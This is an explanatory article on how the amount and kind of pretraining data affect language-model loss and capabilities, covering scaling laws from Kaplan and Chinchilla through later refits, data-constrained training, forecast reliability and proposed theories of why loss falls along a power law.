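# Why more pretraining data makes language models more capable, and how little is known about which data produce which behaviours

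## What do pretraining and "more data is better" mean?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given the opening of a passage, it computes a probability for every piece of text that could come next. A program can then produce an answer, a letter or software by picking one piece, appending it and repeating. The first and longest stage of building these models is pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next piece of text in a corpus, a very large collection of web pages, books, scientific papers, code and other text.

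Pretraining a model on more text improves its predictions by an amount that developers can forecast fairly well. However, developers generally cannot identify which texts gave the model a particular ability or habit. Wang, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Develop Data Probes to Fundamentally Understand How Data Affects LLM Performance*, call the relationship between the properties of data and the behaviour of models an open problem, and add that most of the rules developers follow hold only case by case.

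### Scoring a sentence by hand

The pieces of text are called tokens. Each token is a word or part of a word, and developers feed text to a model and measure it in tokens. A parameter, or weight, is one of the adjustable numbers inside the network. The network combines the incoming tokens with its parameters, layer by layer, to produce a list of probabilities for the next token. The numbers of parameters and training tokens are now very large. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese model whose parameters anyone can download, gives 1.6 trillion parameters and 33 trillion pretraining tokens for the larger of the model's two versions.

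Take an arithmetic problem with its answer: "Maria buys 3 boxes of 12 pencils and gives 8 away. She keeps 28 pencils." Suppose a model has processed everything up to "She", and count each of the last three words as one token. The model gives "keeps" a probability of 0.5, since other verbs would fit as well. It gives "28" only 0.1, because it is bad at sums. Once "28" is in place, it gives "pencils" 0.8. The penalty for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next:

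| Token | Probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| keeps | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 28 | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| pencils | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| Average | | 1.07 |

That average is the loss. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero, and each halving of a probability adds 0.69 to the penalty for that token. Chang's *Scaling Laws for LLMs* gives the loss for a text of N tokens as L = −(1/N) Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁), where each term is the log-probability of one token given all the tokens before it. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here about 2.9, which means that on average the model is about as unsure as if it had to choose among three equally likely tokens. Log-perplexity is therefore the same as the loss. Developers compute the loss on text kept out of training, so that a model cannot score well by memorising.

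The example also shows that the average loss can fall by the same amount whether or not the model gets better at arithmetic. Raising the probabilities of "keeps" and "pencils" to 0.95 each lowers the loss from 1.07 to 0.80, even though "28", the only one of the three that depends on arithmetic, stays at 0.1. Raising "28" from 0.1 to 0.225 and leaving the other two unchanged also lowers the loss to 0.80.

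This exercise can teach a network more than word order. A network can predict "pencils" by repeating a noun from the previous sentence, but to predict answers like "28" reliably across thousands of problems with different numbers, it needs some procedure that works out the sum. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), describes pretraining as a way of acquiring knowledge about language and the world by predicting tokens.

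### How billions of documents end up in the same numbers

The parameters start out as random numbers, and gradient descent turns them into useful ones. The computer takes a batch of text and calculates the average loss on it. It then calculates a slope for every parameter, which is how much the loss would rise or fall if that parameter were slightly larger. It moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then takes the next batch. In the simplest version, the step is the slope times a small constant, the learning rate. With a slope of 2 and a learning rate of 0.0003, a parameter goes down by 0.0006. Using batches steadies the process, because parameters may fluctuate if the computer adjusts them after every single item (Wollowski, 2024, *Large Language Models*).

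*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI released together with their training data. The version with 7 billion parameters was trained on a corpus of 5.9 trillion tokens, in batches of about 4 million. That is well over a million batches, and each one adjusted all 7 billion parameters. A page of pencil problems somewhere in the corpus affected the model only as part of an average over its whole batch.

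This is why nobody can read the source of a behaviour off the weights. A parameter is a running total of the changes made during training, and like a bank balance, it doesn't show the individual deposits. The weights also have too little room to store a record of those changes, since the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 saw about 840 tokens per parameter. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), a researcher's essay, describes training as compressing the data into a model that learns "a shadow of that distribution". The same parameters are also used for several purposes at once. Language models represent many more features than their internal layers have dimensions, which researchers call superposition, and Liu, in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, traces part of the loss to the resulting interference.

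A ten-dollar deposit adds ten dollars to a bank account whenever it arrives, but the step that a document causes depends on the values of all the parameters at that moment, and so on every document that came before. This makes a document's contribution even harder to trace. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) note in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that data from late in training have a larger influence on the finished model. To find out what a page of pencil problems contributed, a researcher has to retrain the model without it or estimate the result of doing so. One way to estimate it is with influence functions, which approximate the effect of giving one document slightly more or less weight.

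### Pretraining, midtraining and post-training

Midtraining is a shorter, final part of pretraining that uses selected data, often rich in mathematics, code and worked questions. *OctoThinker* (2025) says that the term has no agreed definition and reportedly first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024, while *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) treats midtraining as a separate stage. Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant, using example instructions and answers, pairs of better and worse responses, and tasks on which the model earns a reward for success. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (September 2026) describes the same sequence for a new open model, so it is still in use.

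Olmo 3 was pretrained on 5.9 trillion tokens of text (5.5 trillion for the 32-billion-parameter version), followed by midtraining on 100 billion tokens per run and a short stage on long documents. For the larger version, these stages took about 47 of the 56 days between the start of training and the evaluation of the first finished reasoning model, and post-training took the other nine.

Midtraining supplied less than 2 percent of the smaller Olmo 3's pretraining tokens, but the model's score on a set of mathematics benchmarks rose from 23.5 before this stage to 59.8 after it. The share varies a good deal between developers, and in Marin 8B, another open model in the same comparison, the corresponding stage supplied about a tenth of the tokens. The earlier training was still necessary, since midtraining started from a network that already handled English, code and some arithmetic. The choice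 of text may not account for the whole gain, because the learning rate also follows a different schedule in each stage. But such a large gain from so few tokens is hard to reconcile with the idea that only the number of tokens matters.

Training in stages also makes it harder to trace where a skill came from. If a finished assistant solves the pencil problem, it may have learned the skill from web pages, from the problems selected for midtraining or from rewarded practice afterwards. Frontier models can involve even more stages. DeepSeek-V4's developers post-trained separate expert models for mathematics, coding and other domains, then trained a single model to imitate them all.

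### What "more data is better" claims

There is solid evidence that training on additional fresh text of similar quality lowers a model's average loss on unseen text of the same kind. This doesn't establish which abilities improve. The popular claim is broader, as in Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026): "Training data size directly impacts model performance."

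According to a well-known rule from 2022, the best balance for a fixed amount of computing is roughly 20 tokens of training data per parameter. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that recent production systems use hundreds or even thousands. Developers pay for the extra training because a small model trained on a great deal of text is cheaper to run than a larger one.

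Part of the benefit of pretraining seems to come from practising prediction, whatever the text is about. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) cites experiments in which models that first trained on meaningless synthetic sequences did better when they later learned tasks in natural language. Some of the benefit that seems to come from a particular document may therefore be one that almost any structured sequence could have provided.

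### Capability and behaviour

A capability is what a model can do when asked. Researchers usually measure it with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. GSM8K is the usual benchmark for arithmetic word problems. Behaviour is a wider term that covers anything a model does, including the facts it states, the skills it uses and the choices it tends to make. Solving the pencil problem is a capability, while writing out the multiplication before the subtraction, or asking whether Maria needs more pencils, is a behaviour.

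Capability and behaviour are easy to confuse because a benchmark measures a capability only through behaviour. Ettinger and colleagues found an example when they tested instruction data for midtraining. In one trial, the data contained special markers for the beginning and end of a speaker's turn, which the model had never seen in pretraining. The score on GSM8K fell from 49.4 to 0, but was 46.0 when the same template was written in ordinary text. The model had learned to print the markers, which interfered with the program that extracts the answers, so the zero is poor evidence that the model had lost its ability to do arithmetic. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that a benchmark score samples one facet of a capability and does not define it.

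### Three kinds of knowledge about data

Understanding the effect of data can mean forecasting the loss, forecasting the effect of a change in the data, or explaining how data produce the mechanisms inside the model. Someone could do any one of these without being able to do the others, so saying only that developers do or do not "understand" the effect of data is too vague to be useful.

**Predicting the loss from the amount of data** is well developed. A scaling law, a formula fitted to smaller training runs, gives the expected loss for a chosen number of parameters and tokens. Biderman and colleagues describe such forecasts as routine, and say that laboratories use them to plan runs and to notice early when one is going wrong. The researcher Samuel Bowman, quoted by Willison (2023), calls this kind of precision unusual in the history of software and credits it with giving teams the confidence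 to propose projects that cost many millions of dollars. But Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, find that published studies of scaling laws disagree even on the best ratio of tokens to parameters. For the pencil problem, a scaling law gives the average penalty over a vast amount of text in which "28" is a single token, but it doesn't predict whether the model will get the sum right.

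**Predicting what a given change of data will do** is partly possible. Full prediction would mean knowing in advance how many more word problems a model would solve if mathematics replaced a tenth of its web text, and what it would get worse at. Developers can predict the direction of some effects. Ettinger and colleagues compared two short runs of 5 billion tokens, one on web text alone and one that included synthetic reasoning problems. The reasoning data raised the score on GSM8K, a test of arithmetic word problems, from 18.4 to 26.8, and the score on a programming test from 7.9 to 19.5. The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 55.2 to 53.7. Most people would have expected the gain in arithmetic, but it took the experiment to show how large it was and how much general knowledge the model lost.

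It can be hard to predict even whether particular data will raise or lower a score. The same team discovered that all of GSM8K had leaked into its midtraining data. In matched runs of 100 billion tokens, the model did better on GSM8K after the team removed the leaked questions, although leaks inflated the scores on several other benchmarks. The removal probably helped on GSM8K because the leaked copies used a different format from the test, an explanation the developers of Marin had proposed for a similar finding.

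**Explaining how data create the mechanism behind a behaviour** is rare. For the pencil problem, an explanation would identify the parts of the network that pick out 3 and 12, multiply them and subtract 8. It would also show which texts caused those parts to form, and confirm this by changing the texts and checking that the parts form differently or not at all. Wang and colleagues point out that researchers can now describe the mechanisms models use for certain mathematical operations, but understand little about how different types of training data lead to them. Biderman and colleagues attribute the gap to common practice in the field, where most such work describes what a single finished model computes but doesn't explain why training produced that computation.

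Even when a data change improves a model, the reason can remain unknown. The reasoning problems in the Olmo 3 trial may have helped because they taught arithmetic, because they taught the model to lay out its steps, or because they resembled the test. The rise from 18.4 to 26.8 fits all three explanations. Matlin and colleagues therefore call for a separately validated account of how data, internal representations and behaviour are linked. They cite one experiment that provides part of this account. Targeted changes to pretraining data altered the emergence of particular attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, and the model's ability to learn from examples in its input changed at the same time. Matlin and colleagues limit this finding to the model, data and intervention tested.

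## How predictable is the gain from more data?

Researchers were measuring how error falls with more training data long before large language models existed. In 2001 Michele Banko and Eric Brill trained programs to choose between easily confused words, such as "then" and "than", on larger and larger parts of a billion-word corpus. Li and colleagues note in their survey that the average error followed a power law, which means that each doubling of the data cuts the error by the same percentage. If one doubling removes 5 percent of the error, the next removes 5 percent of what remains but takes twice as much new text.

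Theoretical work from the 1990s implied that error is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data, or even to the amount itself. Hestness, Narang and colleagues tested this at Baidu in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They trained networks for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition on increasingly large portions of a dataset, and looked for the best model size for each portion. In all four fields the results followed a power law, but a much flatter one than the theory implied. For models that predict whole words, the exponent was 0.066, so doubling the text lowered the loss by less than 5 percent. Halving the loss would take more than 35,000 times the text, compared with four times under a square-root law.

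Two quite different network designs gave almost the same exponent for word prediction. A better design lowered the whole error curve without making it steeper. No theory of the time predicted these exponents, so the team had to measure them.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) extended the finding to the transformer, the network design behind almost all current language models. Its experiments mainly varied the data from 22 million to 23 billion tokens and the models up to 1.5 billion parameters. When the amount of text was the bottleneck, the loss fell by about 6 percent for every doubling of the data (an exponent of 0.095).

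"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also estimated how best to divide a fixed amount of computing between model size and data. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, so a larger model has to be trained on fewer tokens. Given ten times the computing, the paper's results favoured a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as many tokens. Its scaling law influenced the size of OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens.

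### The Chinchilla formula

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind reached a different conclusion in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). After training more than 400 models, they recommended increasing parameters and training tokens in equal proportion. To test this, they trained a new model, Chinchilla, with the same computing budget as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters and was trained on more than four times as much text. It scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, against 60.0 percent for Gopher.

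The team estimated the best balance in three ways, one of which was to fit this formula to the final losses of its training runs:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor. Text is partly unpredictable, and nobody could know for certain whether the word after "She" will be "keeps" or "has".
- A/N^α, the size term, is the extra loss from having a network of limited size. It shrinks as parameters increase.
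- B/D^β, the data term, is the extra loss from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text. It shrinks as tokens increase, and β, the data exponent, sets how fast.

The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters, the size term is about 0.08. With 1.4 trillion tokens, the data term is about 0.16 and the predicted loss is 1.94. With ten times as many tokens, 14 trillion, the data term falls by a little under half, to 0.09, and the predicted loss falls to 1.86, which lowers the perplexity from about 6.9 to 6.4. The other terms don't change, so even unlimited text could not take the predicted loss for a model of this size below 1.77.

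### Why the estimates disagreed

The two teams give different exponents for how the best model size grows with the computing budget. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind put the exponent near 0.5. Kaplan and colleagues had found 0.88, or 0.73 after a correction for batch size. Hoffmann's team suspected that Kaplan's runs had used the wrong schedule for lowering the learning rate.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested that explanation with more than 900 training runs and found that it accounts for little. They copied the main features of Kaplan's set-up on a corpus of web text, obtained an exponent of 0.84, and then corrected one thing at a time:

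- Kaplan's team had left out the cost of the network's last layer, which turns its internal state into probabilities. In the smallest models this omission hid roughly 90 percent of the computing. Counting it lowered the exponent to 0.71.
- Training begins with a warmup, during which the learning rate rises to its full value. Kaplan's warmup was so long that small models used up much of their budget on it. Shortening it brought the exponent to 0.60.
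- Matching the later decay of the learning rate to each run's length, the DeepMind team's own explanation, moved it only to 0.57.
- Tuning the batch size, the learning rate and one other optimizer setting for each model size gave 0.50, even without any decay.

In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) attribute much of the gap to a related choice by Kaplan's team, which left embedding parameters out of its count. These parameters convert tokens into numbers the network can process, and they make up a large share of a small model. Developers seem to have trained a generation of very large models on too little text partly because of choices that mattered only in small models.

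The published constants in the Chinchilla formula matched DeepMind's data badly. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Chinchilla Scaling* by recovering 240 of DeepMind's results from the colours of the dots in a published chart and fitting the formula again. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 caused part of the mismatch. The fitting program had also stopped too early because the DeepMind team averaged the errors over its runs instead of adding them up, as one of the team's lead authors confirmed.

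| | Published constants | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.817 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.348 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.366 |
| Predicted loss, 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Predicted loss, 70 billion parameters, 14 trillion tokens | 1.86 | 1.93 |
| Best number of tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's budget | about 70 | about 20 |

With the refitted constants, ten times as much text lowers the loss by about 0.04, roughly half the gain that the published constants give. The practical advice to train on about 20 tokens per parameter held up better. DeepMind used that ratio for Chinchilla, and its other two methods had given about the same ratio. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) later found that the parameter counts behind the study were ambiguous by up to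 15 percent, but the best ratio stayed close to 20 whichever count they used.

### Training past the compute-optimal point

GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, was trained on WebText, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Kaplan and colleagues used an extended version of WebText with 23 billion tokens, so GPT-2's own corpus was smaller. DeepSeek-V4 was trained on 33 trillion tokens, more than 1,400 times as many as in the extended version.

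| Model | Year | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 2021 | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Olmo 3, smaller version | 2025 | 7 billion | 5.9 trillion | 840 |
| DeepSeek-V4, larger version | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 33 trillion | 21 |

DeepSeek-V4's ratio looks low because the network uses only a small share of its parameters for each token. Olmo 3 is more typical, with about forty times the compute-optimal amount of text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the Chinchilla ratio is optimal only for minimizing loss on a fixed training budget, which excludes the cost of running the model afterwards.

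Under the refitted formula, a model with 35 billion parameters, half of Chinchilla's size, would reach Chinchilla's predicted loss after about 3.6 trillion tokens. Training it would take some 30 percent more computing, but it would then need half as much to process each token. At roughly 2N operations per token, the savings would make up for the extra training after about 2.5 trillion tokens of use, and a popular model can save far more computing than the extra training used. A model with 7 billion parameters could not reach the same loss with any amount of text, because E and its size term already add up to 2.00, which is above that loss.

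Loss remains fairly predictable even when a model is trained on far more data than is compute-optimal. In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) trained small models, most of them on 20 tokens per parameter, and used the results to predict the loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 900 billion tokens, about 640 per parameter. Training the larger model took 300 times as much computing as the small-model experiments.

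### When text runs short

The Chinchilla formula applies to text that the model trains on only once. DeepMind projected that a compute-optimal model with 10 trillion parameters would need 216 trillion tokens, more than six times DeepSeek-V4's corpus. A developer who runs out of good text can train on the same corpus again, but each further pass, or epoch, improves the model less than the one before.

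Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, extended the formula to this case. They replaced D with an effective number of tokens:

D_eff = D + D · R\* · (1 − e^(−r/R\*))

Here D is the number of fresh tokens, r is the number of extra passes and R\* is a fitted constant. When r is small compared with R\*, the added part is close to D · r, so repeated text is worth nearly as much as new text. As r grows, the bracket approaches 1 and the added part levels off at D · R\*, so repetition adds at most the equivalent of R\* times the corpus in new text.

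In this law R\* is the same for every model. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, trained models of 14 to 600 million parameters and found that R\* varies a good deal, falling as models get larger and as the amount of fresh text per parameter rises. Their fitted constants put R\* at about 4 for a model with 600 million parameters and 12 billion fresh tokens. Three extra passes would be worth about 2.1 fresh copies of the corpus and nine about 3.6, and the limit for any number of passes would be about 4. For a model with 7 billion parameters and the same ratio of fresh text to parameters, the limit would be only about 1.5.

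Developers often follow a rule of thumb of up to four passes over a corpus. Qin and colleagues conclude that the rule suits models of around 3 billion parameters trained at the Chinchilla ratio, and that larger or more heavily trained models should use fewer passes. This recommendation is less certain than the trend within their experiments because it applies to models several times larger than any they trained.

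They also tried paraphrasing, using a small language model to rewrite each document as a table, a list of questions or a similar format. At 20 tokens per parameter, paraphrases were clearly more useful than repetition for models below about 50 million parameters and clearly less useful above about 190 million. A stronger paraphrasing model might do better. Another weakness of this family of formulas is that an extra pass can never do harm, but in practice a model that sees the same text too often can get worse on new text. Qin and colleagues point to a rival law by Lovelace and colleagues (2026) that includes a penalty for this.

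### How far ahead a forecast can reach

*Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) used two large sets of runs to measure how well the Chinchilla formula predicts the loss of high-compute runs from low-compute ones. Within the range of the fitted runs, the formula missed the true loss by about 0.8 percent on average. The error was 1.4 to 2.0 percent for runs with more tokens than the fitted runs, and 2.5 to 5.2 percent for models that were both larger and trained on more text. A 2 percent error on a loss of 1.97 is about 0.04, which is as much as the refitted constants predict the loss would fall with ten times the text.

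Part of the error arises because the formula adds the size term and the data term, which implies that extra text lowers a small model's loss exactly as much as a large model's. In the runs Videau and colleagues examined, large models gained more. Raising the sum of the two terms to a fitted power before adding E allows for this, and it cut the error on longer runs to between 0.6 and 0.9 percent.

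Even with a better formula, a few dozen runs may not be enough to determine its constants. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) searched for constants that fitted four published sets of runs at least as well as those from the standard procedure, then extended the resulting curves to 300 times the largest training budget. Depending on the set, the curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the computing needed to reach the same loss. Some of this spread arose because the standard procedure had missed the best fit, but in a test on artificial data, two fits within 1 percent of the best still differed by a factor of 75. The differences are so large because the curves are nearly flat, so a small change in predicted loss corresponds to a large change in computing. Gadre and colleagues' successful forecast shows that long extrapolations can work, but other forecasts may have been equally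 consistent with their data.

The Chinchilla formula shows a similar weakness on the original DeepMind runs. According to *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), it describes the runs well when fitted to all of them at once, but when it is fitted only to those that used less compute, its predictions for the larger runs get less accurate as the gap in compute grows.

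Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, asked how small the experiments can be. They fitted the law to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on models of up to 268 million. At each size they tried different combinations of hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate. With 4 combinations per size, they saw no scaling law. With 16, the results were still too noisy for a reliable fit. With 64, the law was visible but extrapolated poorly, and only 256 gave an accurate one.

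This is because small models are much more sensitive to these settings. About 8 percent of random combinations brought a 4-million-parameter model close to its best loss, compared with 28 percent for a 134-million-parameter model. Four random tries therefore have about a 73 percent chance of getting close for the larger model, but only about 28 percent for the smaller one. If the small models are badly tuned, their losses are too high by varying amounts, which hides the curve. Thorough tuning is practical at this scale, since a single run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million.

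Even with tuning, distant forecasts can still be unreliable. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the law to separate samples of 128 runs, the curves agreed near the data, but the estimates of E varied widely. Far beyond the data, the other two terms are close to zero, so the forecast depends almost entirely on the estimate of E.

These laws leave out what the text is about. D is a count of tokens, so a page of pencil problems and an equally long page of football scores change the prediction by the same amount. The content of a corpus can affect the forecast only through the fitted constants, which vary between corpora. The data exponent is 0.37 in the refit of DeepMind's runs, 0.35 in Muennighoff and colleagues' fit for a collection of web pages called C4, and 0.44 in Qin and colleagues' fit for part of the Olmo 3 corpus. The models and fitting methods also differed, so it is unclear how much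 of the variation is due to the text. Some newer laws include the share of each kind of text, but a developer using the standard formula has to train new models on a new corpus to find its constants. Lourie and colleagues expect two models with the same loss to have the same capabilities only if both learned from the same data, so their small experiments are useful for comparing network designs but not for choosing between corpora.

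## Why does the loss fall along a power law?

The formulas that forecast the loss do not explain why the loss above the floor E falls along a power law. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) still call the reason unclear in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*.

In some proposed explanations, the exponent of the power law depends on a statistical property of the corpus, so a different corpus would give a steeper or flatter curve. In others, the exponent comes from the way networks learn, and almost any large corpus would give the same one.

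An early geometric explanation, by Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan, treats examples as points on a surface with d dimensions, roughly one for each way in which examples can vary. If D points cover such a surface evenly, the distance between neighbours shrinks as D^(−1/d). With d = 2, a hundred times as many points bring neighbours ten times closer, but with d = 20, only 1.26 times closer. A network that fills the gaps between known examples would therefore improve slowly on data that vary in many ways. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, object that text consists of discrete tokens and has no obvious surface of this kind. *Neural scaling laws rooted in the data distribution* tries to keep the geometric idea by combining it with a newer theory based on skills. Its model, which comes from the physics of percolation, produces datasets that form either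 one dominant surface or many separate clusters whose sizes follow a power law. Each cluster corresponds to a skill in the newer theory.

### Many skills, from common to rare

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose that a model learns separate facts and skills, which they call quanta. Each quantum is either learned or not, and the model learns the most useful ones first. Predicting text requires a few quanta constantly and most of them rarely. The theory assumes that the k-th most commonly needed quantum has a frequency p_k proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is a positive constant.

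The power law for the loss then takes three steps:

1. Suppose that a network learns a skill once its training data contain τ examples that use it. D examples contain about D · p_k uses of skill k, so the rarest skill it learns, number n, is the one for which D · p_n = τ. Because p_n is proportional to n^−(α+1), n grows as D^(1/(α+1)).
2. Suppose also that every example calls for one skill, and that a missing skill always costs the same extra loss. The remaining loss is then proportional to the combined frequency of all the skills after number n, and this sum shrinks as n^−α.
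3. Putting the first result into the second gives a remaining loss that falls as D^(−α/(α+1)).

With α = 0.4 and a threshold of 100 examples, the numbers come out as follows:

| Training examples | Skills learned | Share of examples that need a missing skill |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 12 | 30% |
| 100,000 | about 62 | 15% |
| 1,000,000 | about 320 | 8% |

Ten times the data gives the network about five times as many skills and roughly halves the remaining loss. Returns diminish because each new skill is rarer than the last. The first 12 skills cover 70 percent of all examples, while the roughly 258 the network adds in the last row cover only 7 percent.

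Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task to check that this can happen in a real network. The task contained 500 small puzzles, whose frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4. In each puzzle, the network received a string of 100 ones and zeros and had to work out whether three particular positions held an odd or even number of ones. The positions differed from puzzle to puzzle. The loss on each puzzle stayed flat for a while and then dropped. The drops came at different times, so the average loss over all 500 fell smoothly.

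The number of puzzles learned grew with the data about as the theory predicts, but the theory's predictions of the loss exponents were less accurate. For training steps, the predicted exponent was 0.29 and the measured one was about 0.45, because the network learned rare puzzles faster than expected. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) likewise finds that the quantization model usually underestimates this exponent. It also notes that the model fails if skill frequencies fall exactly as 1/k, as word frequencies roughly do, because the predicted exponent is then zero and a larger network would bring no power-law gain.

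The evidence from language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of each model in Pythia, a family of open models, on about ten million tokens. On some tokens the loss dropped abruptly at a certain model size, as it should if the prediction depends on one skill. On most tokens it fell at several sizes. This fits the theory if most predictions depend on several skills, but the team concedes that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. Even the abrupt drops could be noise, since there was only one training run for each model size.

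The team also tried to find the skills directly. For each of 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well, they calculated the gradient, the slope of the loss for every parameter. They clustered tokens with similar gradients, on the assumption that the model uses the same parts of the network for them. Many clusters were recognisable skills, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. If the theory is right, cluster sizes should follow a power law with an exponent of about −1.08, and the measured value was −1.24. This is weak support, because the team puts the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, and the method gave −1.1 on the artificial puzzles, where the true exponent was −1.4. The expected value is also doubtful, because it comes from a fit that left out the floor of the loss. When Barkeshli and colleagues included the floor, the Pythia exponent nearly doubled, which would move the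 expected value to about −1.16.

The quantization model also predicts how the two exponents in the Chinchilla formula are related. In the model, a network's size limits how many skills it can hold, which makes the parameter exponent equal to α. The data exponent should then be α/(α+1), which is always smaller than α. The published Chinchilla constants roughly agree, since a parameter exponent of 0.34 implies a data exponent of 0.25 and the published value was 0.28. With the corrected constants, the predicted data exponent is 0.26, but the refitted value is 0.37. Michaud and colleagues, writing before the correction, already considered the exponents from different studies too messy to show whether the prediction holds.

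### More text makes more context useful

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* that extra training text lowers the loss mainly by letting a model use tokens from further back. To predict "28" in the pencil problem, a model needs the "3", which is twelve tokens earlier, counting the full stop as a token. If it can use only the last five tokens, it gets back as far as the "8" and misses the "3".

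Their theory relies on two properties of a corpus:

- **How much a longer context helps.** The conditional entropy H_n is the lowest loss that any predictor could reach if it saw only the previous n tokens. It falls towards a floor as n grows, and the theory assumes that the part above the floor shrinks as n^−γ.
- **How quickly tokens become unrelated.** One can count how often each token appears n places after each other token and subtract the number expected by chance. The theory assumes that the strength of the strongest pattern in these counts falls as n^−β.

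Counts from a corpus of D tokens contain random errors proportional to 1/√D. A pattern at distance n can be detected only if n^−β is larger than this noise, so the longest useful distance grows as D^(1/(2β)). If a model quickly learns to make good use of everything within that distance, its remaining loss is due to the tokens still out of reach. Replacing n in n^−γ with the longest useful distance gives a remaining loss that falls as D^(−γ/(2β)).

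Cagnetta and colleagues tested this on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They measured γ and β, calculated the exponent from them, and compared it with the learning curves of transformers they trained from scratch on different amounts of text.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ | 0.325 | 0.265 |
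| β | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Predicted data exponent | 0.185 (0.172 to 0.198) | 0.141 (0.116 to 0.166) |
| Measured, first 5 points of the curve | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Measured, all points used | 0.149 to 0.175 (12 points) | 0.147 to 0.161 (8 points) |

For TinyStories, these values mean that ten times as much text makes the useful context 3.7 times longer and removes about 35 percent of the remaining loss. The full TinyStories curve is flatter than predicted, although the ranges still overlap. The theory allows for some flattening at the end, when the useful context approaches the longest input the model accepts.

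The same theory passed a harder test. Cagnetta and colleagues calculated the loss separately for predictions based on n previous tokens, with n = 1, 2 and so on, and got a different curve for each n. When they multiplied each loss by n^γ and divided the amount of data by n^(2β), the curves fell almost on top of each other, which would be hard to achieve by chance. The fit was less neat for a Llama-style model on TinyStories, whose curves lined up best with β between 0.6 and 0.7, well below the measured 0.88.

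The measurements have weaknesses. Nobody can calculate γ by counting, because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with their length. The team instead estimated it from the losses of its own trained models, and the WikiText estimate rests on three points. The useful context in these experiments reached only a few tens of tokens, whereas current models accept more than 100,000. The theory concerns statistical links between pairs of tokens, so it can indicate how much text a model needs before it can use the "3", but not how the model learns to multiply it by 12.

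### Power laws from data that contain none

Both of these theories derive a power law in the loss from power laws in the text. Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether a power law in the loss requires power laws in the data. They created a random network of 8,192 points and about 53,000 links, in which every pair of points was equally likely to be linked. They then generated sequences by random walks, moving at each step to one of the linked points (about 13 on average) with equal probability. The points visited served as tokens, and small transformers learned to predict the next one. In these sequences, the frequencies of points and steps don't follow a power law, and the correlation between tokens falls exponentially with distance, which is much faster than a power law.

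The loss still fell along a power law as the data increased, with an exponent of about 0.75. The mean squared error of the power-law fit was about 24 times smaller than that of an exponential fit.

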